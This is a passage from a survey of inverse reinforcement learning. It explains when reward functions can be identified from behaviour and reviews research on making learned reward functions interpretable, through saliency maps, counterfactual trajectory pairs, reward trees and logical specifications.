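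*Redistribution* means moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. When the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery, it gets 2 if the battery lasts and −3 if it runs out, which are equally likely. Swapping the two rewards would keep the average at −0.5, and the robot would behave identically.

This ambiguity does no harm if the user only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, but it matters when the environment changes. Suppose the robot gets a better battery, which runs out in only one low-battery search in ten. Under the original rewards, the robot should now search on a low battery, which is worth 15.7, compared with 14.8 for recharging first. Under the swapped rewards, a search gives an average reward of −2.5, and the robot should keep recharging. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever an action's transition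 probabilities have changed, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can imply any average reward for that action.

Their proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible, but shaping can still mislead. Suppose we store the shaped corridor rewards in a table indexed by state and action, then put a wall between states 2 and 3. An agent in state 3 that tries to step back now stays where it is, but the table still gives it a reward of 2.5. Bumping into the wall forever has a discounted return of 25, so an agent trained on this table would never leave. Adversarial IRL discards its shaping term to avoid such errors.

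### Observing more than one environment

Cao and colleagues found exactly how much is missing for an agent with softmax noise. If the observer knows the policy π, the transitions, the discount factor and the noise scale λ, then for any values v(s) that one cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward function produces both that policy and those values:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(s′)

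The can-collecting robot has two possible actions when its battery is high and three when it is low, so there are five rewards, one for each action in each state. Its policy provides only three independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves two numbers undetermined, one for each state. Behaviour depends on immediate and future rewards together, and the observer can't separate them.

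Observing a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor can provide the missing information. Suppose a student chooses each evening between rest, which gives a reward of 0, and study, which gives x at once and y in an exam one period later. With a noise scale of 1, the log-odds of studying are x + γy, where γ is the discount factor. A student with γ = 0.9 studies on 69 per cent of evenings, which gives log-odds of 0.8. She may enjoy studying and care nothing about the exam (x = 0.8, y = 0), or she may dislike studying and want the grade (x = −1, y = 2). Another student with the same rewards but γ = 0.5 studies half the time, which gives log-odds of 0. Only x = −1 and y = 2 fit both students.

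Cao and colleagues proved the general result that the behaviour of two agents who share a reward function but face different discount factors or transition probabilities determines that function up to an added constant, provided that the environments differ enough. They differ enough if no shaping in one environment, other than adding a constant, changes the rewards in the same way as some shaping in the other. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if two such shapings coincide, the shaped reward explains both agents' behaviour as well as the true one does. If the environments only just meet the condition, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities cause large errors in the inferred reward.

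Observing one agent may be enough to identify its reward if the agent acts for a fixed number of steps. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies when an observer can identify the reward in an MDP. As Cao and colleagues restate the result, it covers noisy agents with a fixed number of steps, actions with deterministic outcomes, and rewards that don't change over time. On the last step only the immediate reward counts, so the agent's choices show how the rewards for different actions in the same state compare. Its earlier choices also depend on which states it will reach, so they show how rewards compare between states.

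It is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state, and has at least one more step than it needs to reach the farthest one. A noisy agent in the corridor would qualify with four steps. An environment that forces the agent to alternate between two groups of states does not qualify, because adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from those in the other leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Cao and colleagues extended the result to actions with uncertain outcomes.

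Amin and Singh (2016) showed that if an agent is perfectly rational and its reward depends only on the state, an experimenter who can choose suitable environments can determine that reward up to its scale and an added constant. She might, for example, raise the commuter's toll until the commuter changes route. Amin and Singh call the remaining ambiguity representational. It is harmless because it does not change the agent's preferences.

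### When the planner is unknown too

All these results assume that the observer knows the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They let the planner be any function from rewards to policies, including one with human biases. The observer knows the agent's policy completely and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

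Every reward function then fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy. For the agent that walks straight out of the corridor, the possibilities include these:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the return | 1 for reaching the exit |
| Minimises the return | −1 for reaching the exit |
| Walks to the exit whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
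| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for every step towards the exit |

Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, since the same options exist in each of them. The usual remedy for this kind of problem is Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something, and argued that the rule fails here:

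1. Any pair that fits can be turned into the policy by running the planner on the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The last two pairs in the table consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are close to the minimum.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes a few more lines. A person's true reward function and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
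4. A pair that people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are.

An experiment on anchoring illustrates the fourth step. The last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would need a number for each such effect. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake. People disagree about that across cultures, and they even change their minds when someone argues with them.

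The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express the operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples but do not prove. The third step is also weaker than it sounds. If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, an explanation that needs ten extra bits for the reversal is about a thousand times less likely. That would favour the true reward over its opposite, though the number of bits depends on the language. It would not favour the true pair over the pairs in the second step, which are simpler if the conjecture is right.

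Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) on agents that cannot observe the true reward. For any policy a machine adopts on a person's behalf, there is some reward function under which it incurs at least half the maximum possible loss. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, observation alone cannot rule out that reward function.

### What assumptions can restore

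The proof depends on allowing every conceivable planner, including one that consistently does the opposite of what the person wants, which few people would take seriously. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) accept that the problem is impossible in full generality, but note that the reward is identifiable if the person is fully rational and the observer can design the tasks. They add that some of the assumptions about rationality can be relaxed.

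Two weak assumptions help narrow down the explanations of the agent's behaviour in the corridor. The first is that the agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, which excludes the planner that minimises the return and the one that ignores the reward. The second is that its rewards belong to places and stay the same when the layout changes. We can then test the remaining alternative by moving the exit to the other end. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step to the right would keep walking right, whereas one rewarded for reaching the exit would turn round.

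Armstrong and Mindermann also hope that, with sufficient data, minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward will be enough to infer the reward. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions define what counts as approximately rational and cannot be derived from observation. People often agree when they judge what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. Evans and colleagues (2015) built some into a method that estimates a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards.

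An observer could also treat apparent biases as the best use of limited thinking time, and so assume that the planner is optimal given its limits on computation. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. If the justification for the assumption is that evolution tuned human thinking to ancestral environments, then human goals must also be roughly the same as evolution's, which they reject.

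An assumption that makes the reward identifiable can also make the inferred reward wrong. Skalse and colleagues observe that human demonstrations are rarely optimal and rarely match the softmax rule, so IRL methods are usually *misspecified*, meaning their model of the planner is false. Skalse and Abate later analysed this problem mathematically, including in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

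The error can be large, even in the example of the two students. Suppose the observer believes that the second student's discount factor is 0.8, when it is 0.5. The equations become x + 0.9y = 0.8 and x + 0.8y = 0, which give x = −6.4 and y = 8. The observer concludes that the students dislike studying more than six times as much as they really do, and value the exam four times as much. These rewards fit both students' behaviour perfectly, so the observer can't detect the error from the fit, and more evenings of data would only make the observer more confident.

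Systematic mistakes cause a similar problem. Softmax noise accounts for occasional lapses, but not for a student putting off work every evening and regretting it every morning. A method that assumes softmax noise would treat a hundred such evenings as strong evidence that she prefers rest.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Even an observer who knows an agent's reward may be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting, because behaviour can leave its beliefs ambiguous too. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied this problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assumed that the observer can see the agent's rewards, and that the agent chooses optimally given its beliefs and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it learnt them.

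In one example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. Two patients in five have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for 40 per cent of all patients and B for 60 per cent, so the system chooses B. Then every patient starts taking a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. One model that fits all the earlier data implies that A will now work for 20 per cent of patients and B for 80 per cent. Another model fits equally well but implies 80 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. Nobody has seen how the treatments affect the other three-fifths of patients once their blood pressure is good. The observer doesn't know which model the system uses, so can't tell which treatment it will choose.

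Bellot and colleagues showed that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative does better in its worst case than the decision does in its best case. In the example, B's advantage over A could lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Suppose instead that 90 in every 100 patients already had good blood pressure, and that B worked for 80 of those 90 and A for 30. After the change, B would work for at least 80 in 100 and A for at most 40, so the observer could rule out A. Predictions are therefore safer when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

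An observer who can set the agent's goals can learn much more about its beliefs. IRL infers a goal from a policy and a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that infers the model of the world from a policy and its goals. The algorithm repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two goals and uses the agent's choice to estimate which is more likely to succeed. If the agent does as well as possible at every goal with up to 51 successive parts, the estimate for an event with a true probability of one half is off by at most 0.1. If the agent can only pursue immediate goals, its choices put no useful limit on the error. The method needs an agent that accepts instructions, so it cannot be applied to a log of past behaviour.

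### Choosing interactions that reveal the reward

When an agent responds to the observer, she can run experiments by changing her own behaviour. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, studied games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with softmax noise. In one application, a ranger plans patrols against a poacher whose reward function is unknown.

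For example, suppose the ranger patrols the north and the south of a park equally often. One poacher gets a reward of 2 for hunting where there is no ranger and 0 where there is one. Another doesn't care about rangers and gets 1 anywhere. Both average 1 in each area, so both hunt in each area half the time, and no amount of data from this patrol can distinguish them. If the ranger spends all her time in the north, the cautious poacher goes south 88 per cent of the time, while the indifferent one still hunts in the north half the time. A ranger who wants to protect rare animals in the north needs to know which poacher she faces.

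Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games, no single fixed policy provides enough data for the leader to eliminate her loss, even with unlimited observations. Their algorithm therefore chooses the leader's policies as it goes along, favouring those that will reveal most about the follower's reward. After K interactions, the leader's loss from relying on the estimated reward is at most proportional to d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in the reward. Quadrupling the number of interactions roughly halves this limit. They also proved that, in the hardest games, no algorithm can make the loss shrink faster than 1/√K.

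These guarantees still depend on a model of the planner. The follower's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the follower must respond to each policy according to that reward and the assumed noise. A poacher who realised that the ranger was experimenting could mislead her by hunting for a while in places he did not prefer, and the algorithm would infer that he preferred them.

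## Why are learned reward functions hard to read as explanations?

An agent's goal is often simpler than the way it pursues it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A visitor being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but knows where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues expect the difference in complexity to grow, because people's objectives will stay about as complex while the policies of capable machines become more intricate. On this argument, a reward function should be easier to understand than a policy.

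A goal like "get to the airport" is easy to understand because it is stated in words, but IRL produces numbers, which are hard to use as an explanation for four reasons. The numbers may come from a neural network with no readable parts. They may reflect an arbitrary choice among equivalent rewards. They may be wrong in states that the demonstrations never reached. Even if they are readable and correct, the reader still has to work out what behaviour they lead to. Few researchers have studied these problems. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers on explainable RL by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, and has no separate category for explaining a reward function.

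### A network with no readable parts

Michaud and colleagues believed they were the first to apply the usual tools for interpreting neural networks to reward functions. They recorded an expert policy in environments with a known reward and trained networks to predict that reward directly, instead of inferring it with IRL. They expected this to give more accurate rewards than learning from noisy human data, so any faults they found would be hard to blame on poor demonstrations.

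They used three tools. A gradient saliency map shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. An occlusion map shows how much the output changes when a region of the image is blurred. Counterfactual inputs are images made by hand to test a guess about what the network is doing.

In the simplest environment, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which is in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network receives one image from before each move and one from after it. The true reward function finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. The saliency maps showed that the network mostly ignored the first image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had instead learnt to give a reward of 1 whenever the second image contained no goal, which works because an agent that reaches the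 goal hides it from view.

Counterfactual inputs supported this guess. When they deleted the goal block, the network's output was close to 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals, it was well below 0. But on ordinary moves in the original environment, the output closely matched the true reward, so checking the network's predictions there would not have exposed the shortcut.

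The saliency maps showed where to look, but a person still had to guess the rule and construct images to test it. That is feasible on a small grid with one goal, but it would be much harder for a network that scores motorway driving, where nobody can write down the true rule for comparison. Michaud and colleagues also found that several other popular techniques, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, worked poorly.

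### Numbers that reflect an arbitrary choice

Michaud and colleagues then used the same network in a grid with goals in both corners. The true reward is still 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere, but the network gave about 0 at a goal and slightly negative numbers elsewhere. A policy trained on the network's output did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal still earned more reward than not reaching one. Someone who only compared the two sets of numbers would wrongly conclude that the network had failed.

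The interpretability tools could not have predicted this, because they treat every change in output as equally important. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly, but it can send the agent somewhere else. Rescaling and potential shaping can change the outputs a great deal without affecting the optimal policy. Rewards that are equivalent in this way can differ greatly in how readable they are, so Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, convert a reward function into a simpler equivalent before they plot it.

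### States the demonstrations never reached

A learned reward function can depend on a spurious feature, as Michaud and colleagues show with an example adapted from earlier work on imitation learning. A car's brake indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, so a reward function fitted to her driving might reward braking when the indicator is on, although the light is not the reason she brakes. A reward based on the light and one based on her actual reason both fit the demonstrations, and they predict different behavior only in situations that the demonstrations do not contain.

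In the Atari game Seaquest, the true reward is 1 when the player scores and 0 otherwise. Occlusion maps showed that the learned reward network relied mostly on the score display. It didn't need to recognize the digits, because any change in those pixels meant that the player had just scored. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, the network relied on the ball instead, because the score display changes one step too late to be useful.

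Removing the display left the Breakout network's output unchanged and made the Seaquest network's output much noisier, as the maps had suggested. Michaud and colleagues then trained policies with and without the display. The table gives each policy's return on the true reward.

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
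| Breakout | Shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Even without its main source of information, the Seaquest reward trained a policy that did better than chance. Relative to the true reward, its performance rose from 41 to 58 per cent, but the table has no error ranges, so the rise may mean nothing. The occlusion maps correctly identified the fragile network but did not show how much the fragility would matter.

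Errors in a learned reward function can sometimes matter a great deal. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object to the first grid that removes all the goal blocks when touched. Their network gives a reward of 1 when no goal is visible, so an agent trained on it would head straight for this object and earn no true reward. Before the object was added, "it wants to reach the goal" would have been a good description of the agent.

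### Explaining a reward with pairs of trajectories

A user could compare the rewards the network gives to different behaviour instead of looking inside it. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) automates this comparison. Each explanation is a pair of short trajectories that start in the same state and then diverge, together with the average reward for each. For example, a car gets 4 for driving straight on and 2 for swerving towards the next lane. The score of 4 would mean little on its own, but the comparison suggests that the reward function penalises swerving.

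A great many pairs are possible, so Wehner rated the quality of each by a weighted sum of scores on six criteria. In a good pair, the two trajectories differ greatly in reward, which he calls validity. They are similar and short, and they diverge at a point where the policy strongly prefers some actions to others. The alternative trajectory is one that a policy trained on the reward might plausibly follow, and the pair differs from those the user has already seen.

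Wehner tried two ways of finding good pairs. The first forces the agent off its original path for three steps, then lets it continue under its usual policy. It does this from every state on the original path and picks the best result. The second, which worked better, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that tries sequences of actions and spends more time on the promising ones.

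To measure how informative the pairs were, Wehner used a regression model as a stand-in for a person. The reward function had also been learnt without people, by applying adversarial IRL to demonstrations from a trained policy. The regression model learnt to predict the two rewards in each pair, and the difference between them, from features of the trajectories that a person might plausibly guess affect the reward. Wehner then compared its predictions with the network's actual rewards on new pairs. The model learnt a substantial amount that carried over to other kinds of trajectory, but it did not capture some aspects of the reward function. Most of the six criteria made the pairs more informative, and validity helped most.

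This shows that the pairs contain usable information about the reward, but not that people can extract it. The regression model was given the relevant features and could process any number of pairs, whereas a person watching two cars has to notice what differs and guess which difference matters. Wehner cites psychological evidence that people reason naturally with counterfactuals, which is a good reason to run the experiment with people.

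The pairs can also mislead if the reward contains shaping. In the corridor with shaped rewards, a pair of one-step trajectories from state 3 would suggest that the agent prefers turning back to leaving. Longer trajectories would reduce the problem, but they do worse on the shortness criterion.

### From a readable reward to behaviour

The can-collecting robot's reward function is easy to read, but we can't tell from it alone whether the robot waits or recharges when its battery is low. To find out, we have to solve equations that also contain the transition probabilities. The robot recharges if the discount factor is above two-thirds and waits if it is below.

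Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, noted that people who understand every feature and weight of a reward function may still be unable to turn them into a plan. They were interested in robots that learn what a person wants, because a person who knows what the robot has misunderstood can teach it more efficiently. They proposed an experiment to compare six kinds of explanation, all for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

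| Explanation | What the person sees |
|---|---|
| Direct reward | Every feature and its weight |
| Feature subset | Some of the features and their weights |
| Abstraction | Features combined into broader concepts, with weights |
| Demonstrations | The best and worst trajectories |
| Policy summary | What the agent does in states where a wrong action would be costly |
| Reward decomposition | How much each part of the reward contributes to the value of an action |

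Sanneman and Shah also proposed four tests of understanding. In two, participants identify the robot's reward, either by describing it in their own words or by picking the relevant features from a list and weighting them. In the other two, participants identify the best behaviour, either by choosing among several trajectories or by producing one themselves. They predicted that explanations in terms of features would work better in simple settings, and that showing behaviour would work better in complex ones.

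*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reported that rewards with more features were harder to understand and raised participants' mental workload. Giving people the reward function directly was effective whether it had few features or many, although full or nearly full information also increased their workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than everything except direct information, and with complex rewards they reduced workload and got better ratings from participants. Even when the reward was complex, the two most successful explanations described the reward rather than the behaviour. This is evidence against the prediction and in favour of reward functions as explanations, provided that their features have names people can understand.

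How well people understand a reward function depends on what they have to do with it. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) took four measures of how closely a person's reward function matches a robot's and used factor analysis to find which ones vary together. She found two components, one for agreement about features and weights and one for agreement about the resulting behaviour. Someone can therefore know the features and weights in a robot's reward function but be less sure how the robot will behave.

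Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) studied abstractions in more detail in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Participants had to find a good path from a start to a goal on a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. In one version the rewards fell off steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other they were random. Participants saw a heat map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions instead of showing the exact rewards.

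The researchers measured each grouping's complexity and distortion. *Complexity* is the number of bits of information a square's region gives about the square. *Distortion* is the average squared error from predicting each square's reward from its region. Suppose four squares have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.5 and −0.7. Grouping the first two together and the last two together gives a complexity of 1 bit and a distortion of 0.01. Pairing 1 with −0.5 and 0.8 with −0.7 has the same complexity but a distortion of 0.56, which is hardly better than putting all four in one region. The software produced good groupings by balancing complexity against distortion. The researchers added deliberately poor ones, such as vertical strips, to separate the effects of the two measures.

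They tested understanding with two scores:

- **Feature ranking.** Participants rank features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise rankings they share with the truth, divided by the number of different rankings in the two lists together. If the true order is A, B, C and a participant answers A, C, B, they share two rankings out of four, so the score is 0.5.
- **Best demonstration.** Participants draw the best path they can. The score is 1 for the best possible path and 0 for the worst. If the best path earns 3 and the worst −2, a path that earns 2 scores 0.8.

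The analysis used responses from 45 of the 51 people who completed the grid survey. Distortion correlated with feature ranking at −0.83 on the random grid and −0.97 on the smooth one, and more weakly with best demonstration, at −0.68 and −0.63. Participants' workload ratings on a standard questionnaire rose with complexity on the random grid (a correlation of 0.53). On the smooth grid the correlation was only 0.23 and could easily have been due to chance, though the effect was significant across both grids combined.

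In a second experiment, rewards depended on colours, and participants collected coloured samples on their way through a grid. Lower distortion was again associated with better feature ranking, but it had no significant correlation with best demonstration, so a more accurate picture of the reward did not reliably help people act on it. Sanneman and colleagues suggest the more complicated visual display as an explanation.

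These conditions made planning easier. The paths were short, and the researchers had chosen tasks that pilot participants could solve optimally once they knew the rewards. The rewards were also written by hand rather than learned by an IRL method. The link between understanding a reward and predicting behaviour could well be weaker for a learned reward in a larger environment.

An explanation that does part of the planning for the reader can still be hard to understand. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes an experiment that tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. Some participants saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected in the future, some saw saliency maps, some saw both, and some saw no explanation. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues found that only the people who saw both understood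 the agent significantly better than those who saw no explanation. But the combination was mentally demanding, and in some situations this group was the worst at predicting the agent's next action.

### The discriminator as an explanation

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022) are more optimistic in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They propose using the discriminator from adversarial IRL to explain a deep model as a whole. Many popular methods explain one decision at a time, so people have to piece together a general picture from examples. The discriminator can score every decision the model makes, so researchers can average its scores over a dataset.

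Xie and colleagues tested this on a neural network that summarises news articles. They trained this "expert" with RL, rewarding it for high ROUGE scores, which measure the overlap between its summaries and human-written ones. They then used adversarial IRL to train a discriminator and a "novice" network that learnt only from the discriminator's rewards. They ran the expert's summaries through the discriminator and looked for patterns in the reward for each word.

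Possessive wh-pronouns, such as "whose", had the highest average reward of any part of speech, followed by other possessive pronouns and superlative adverbs. Xie and colleagues also measured how strongly a word's characteristics were related to its reward, using normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated quantities. The score was 0.42 for the word's frequency, 0.24 for its length and 0.20 for its part of speech. They concluded that the model favours pronouns over nouns, and that word length influences its decisions slightly more than part of speech does.

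These sentences are easy to read and describe thousands of decisions at once, but it is much less clear whether they are true of the expert. If the discriminator had captured what the expert was trying to do, a novice trained on its rewards should write similar summaries. The novice scored 14.2 for single-word overlap, compared with 42.8 for the expert. Poor training could explain some of that gap, since a policy can fail even when its reward is right, and Xie and colleagues regard the result as normal for adversarial IRL. Either way, the result gives little evidence that the discriminator's rewards are faithful to the expert.

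We also know the expert's true reward, because Xie and colleagues chose it. It depended on overlap with a human summary and had no term for pronouns or word length. "Whose" may instead score well because few other words fit where it occurs. If adversarial training succeeds completely, the learned rewards reflect how probable the expert found each word, so words the expert was confident about get high rewards. The analysis also uses the discriminator's full output, including the shaping term that Fu and colleagues discard to get a reward.

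The results don't fully support the claim about pronouns. The ten most rewarding parts of speech include singular and plural nouns, but the only pronouns among them are possessives, not personal pronouns such as "he" and "it". A high average reward for the words the expert used also doesn't show that it would choose a pronoun where a noun was also possible.

Xie and colleagues call their framework's output inherently interpretable, but they did not test it on people. All their evidence concerns the networks, and even for those the agreement is modest. A simple test of understanding would be to show people the statements about pronouns and word length, then ask them which of two summaries of the same article the model wrote.

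## Can a learned reward function be made readable?

There are two main ways to get a readable reward function. One is to learn the function first and then look for a simpler one with the same optimal policies. The other is to restrict the form of the reward before learning starts, so that the result is a small tree, a logical condition, a few weights or a program. "Readable" can mean that the result is short, that its terms have familiar names, or that people who see it predict the agent's behavior better. Sanneman and colleagues tested how well people understood rewards, but the rewards were hand-written. The evidence that learned rewards are readable is mostly about their length and the names of their terms.

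### Searching among equivalent rewards

Jenner and Gleave use potential shaping to search for a more readable equivalent of a learned reward. Their method treats the learned reward r as a black box and trains a potential Φ to make r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as simple as possible. The sparse version minimises the average absolute value of the rewards, and the smooth version minimises the average change in reward from one step to the next. They suggest showing users the best result for each measure, since no single formula captures readability.

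In the corridor example, ignoring signs, the five shaped rewards in the earlier table add up to 16.2 and the original rewards add up to 1. The sparse version produces a third table with the smallest possible total, 0.36. It gives 0 for every step towards the exit, −0.17 for stepping back from state 2 and −0.19 for stepping back from state 3. This table is easy to read and has the same optimal policy, but nothing in it shows that the agent's goal is to reach the exit. It lists the agent's possible mistakes, so it is closer to a description of the policy than of the goal.

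Jenner and Gleave tested their search on a hand-written reward of 1 at a goal square in a 10-by-10 grid. They disguised the reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and each time the search recovered something close to the original.

Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained some with adversarial IRL and others on comparisons between pairs of trajectories. In the grids, both kinds still looked noisy after the search, and those from adversarial IRL were further from the true reward. In a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the search made the learned rewards much simpler but left some noise. The same search had completely removed simple shaping from the true reward, so the remaining noise is probably error in what the network learnt. A user can therefore discover that a reward function is faulty, but not necessarily what is wrong with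 it.

In principle this method loses no accuracy, because the optimal policy stays the same. But shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so an agent trained on the original reward may not behave as a reader would expect from the simplified one. Jenner and Gleave judged readability from the plots and reported no study with other readers.

### Trees of rules

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) make the reward function a decision tree from the start. Each branching point tests a condition, such as whether the goal is less than 1.16 away, and each leaf gives a reward. They learn the tree from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrations, so this is not strictly IRL, but it also produces a learned reward function.

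1. Give each trajectory a score, so that the scores agree with the comparisons as closely as possible.
2. Divide each trajectory's score equally among its time steps.
3. Set the reward of each leaf to the average share of the steps that fall in it.
4. Add the question that most reduces the variation within leaves, and repeat up to a size limit.
5. Remove questions one at a time, and keep the tree that best balances accuracy on the comparisons against the number of leaves.

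For example, suppose each step of the better of two ten-step trajectories gets a share of 1, and each step of the worse one gets 0. The better one spends eight steps near the goal and the worse one spends two, so a question about distance gives a reward of 0.8 near the goal and 0.2 elsewhere. But if the better trajectory also stayed on the left and the worse one on the right, a question about left and right would give rewards of 1 and 0. The algorithm would choose that question because it fits better, even if the person didn't care about sides. Bewley and Lecue call this causal confusion.

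Bewley and Lecue collected comparisons from 62 people on four simulated tasks. Agents trained on the resulting reward trees learnt to balance a pole and land a spacecraft, but failed to reach food in a maze or drive a car reliably to a goal. The car's tree rewarded being close to the goal, as it should, but also penalised leaving a narrow strip around the starting position. The car always started facing right, and most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. Bewley and Lecue could find this error by reading the tree, whereas a neural network would have had no rule to inspect. They were expert readers, though, and the 62 participants only supplied the comparisons.

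In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) measured the loss in accuracy on three simulated flying tasks. A program with a known reward function made 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories. The researchers then measured how much worse an agent performed with the learned reward than with the true one, as a share of the gap between an agent using the true reward and one behaving randomly. They also tried a new way of growing trees, by choosing the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons. The table gives the median loss over ten runs.

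| Task | Tree, old rule | Tree, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 28% | 12% |
| Chase another aircraft | 13% | 4% |
| Land | 6% | 5% |

Neural networks lost about 1 per cent or less on every task. The trees did worst at formation flying, where the true reward was a simple linear function. A tree has to approximate a slope with a series of steps, so a short list of weights would probably have been more accurate and easier to read. Bewley and colleagues suspect that trees perform more like networks when the true reward is less linear, but say this needs more experiments.

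The best tree for the chasing task had 17 leaves. It included the sharp drop in reward below an altitude of 50, although the agent went below that altitude in only 8 of 500 flights. It missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft because no rule used a distance below 43.3. The researchers could also trace a leaf's reward back to the data. The low-altitude leaf had a low reward partly because flights that entered it lost all 49 comparisons with flights that entered the neighbouring leaf. Another leaf depended on a single time step.

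These are useful checks for a developer. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the explanations might also help pilots, but they left human evaluation to future work.

### Conditions on whole trajectories

A reward that depends only on a single state can't express the order of events unless the state records it. Suppose an agent has to open a red door and then a blue one. Once both are open, the room looks the same whichever door the agent opened first. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) instead infers a *specification*, a condition that a whole trajectory either meets or fails.

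A specification can be written as an automaton, a diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. In the two-door example, the agent starts in the stage "nothing open". Opening the red door leads to "red open", and opening the blue door then leads to "done". Opening the blue door first leads to "failed", which the agent cannot leave.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy to calculate the probability of the demonstrations under each candidate specification. Suppose 100 possible trajectories open both doors, and 50 of them open the red door first. If the demonstrator always succeeds, each demonstration has a probability of 1 in 100 under the specification "open both doors" and 1 in 50 under "open red, then blue". After ten demonstrations that all open the red door first, the stricter specification is about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as well supported.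 By the same arithmetic, a specification that allows only the ten recorded trajectories would be even better supported. The result therefore depends on which candidates are considered and how probable each one was before the demonstrations.

Later work made the search practical for longer demonstrations and more complicated conditions. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) uses a compact data structure so that computing time doesn't grow exponentially with episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) searches over automata, using a maximum entropy planner and a separate algorithm that learns automata from labelled examples.

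Specifications are also easy to combine. We can join "deliver the parcel" and "never walk on the flower bed" with "and", and an agent that meets the combined condition meets both. If we add two reward functions, a large enough reward for delivery can make walking on the flower bed worthwhile. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe the rules for combining specifications as typically easy to interpret, and their experiments show how specifications can avoid problems caused by combining rewards ad hoc.

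A specification is readable because of its vocabulary, which somebody has to supply. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. acknowledge that they used a small number of predefined conditions. If an agent has a goal that the vocabulary cannot express, the search cannot find it. A condition that is either met or not is also a poor way to describe trade-offs, such as a commuter's choice between saving time and avoiding tolls.

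### Weights on the consequences of a treatment

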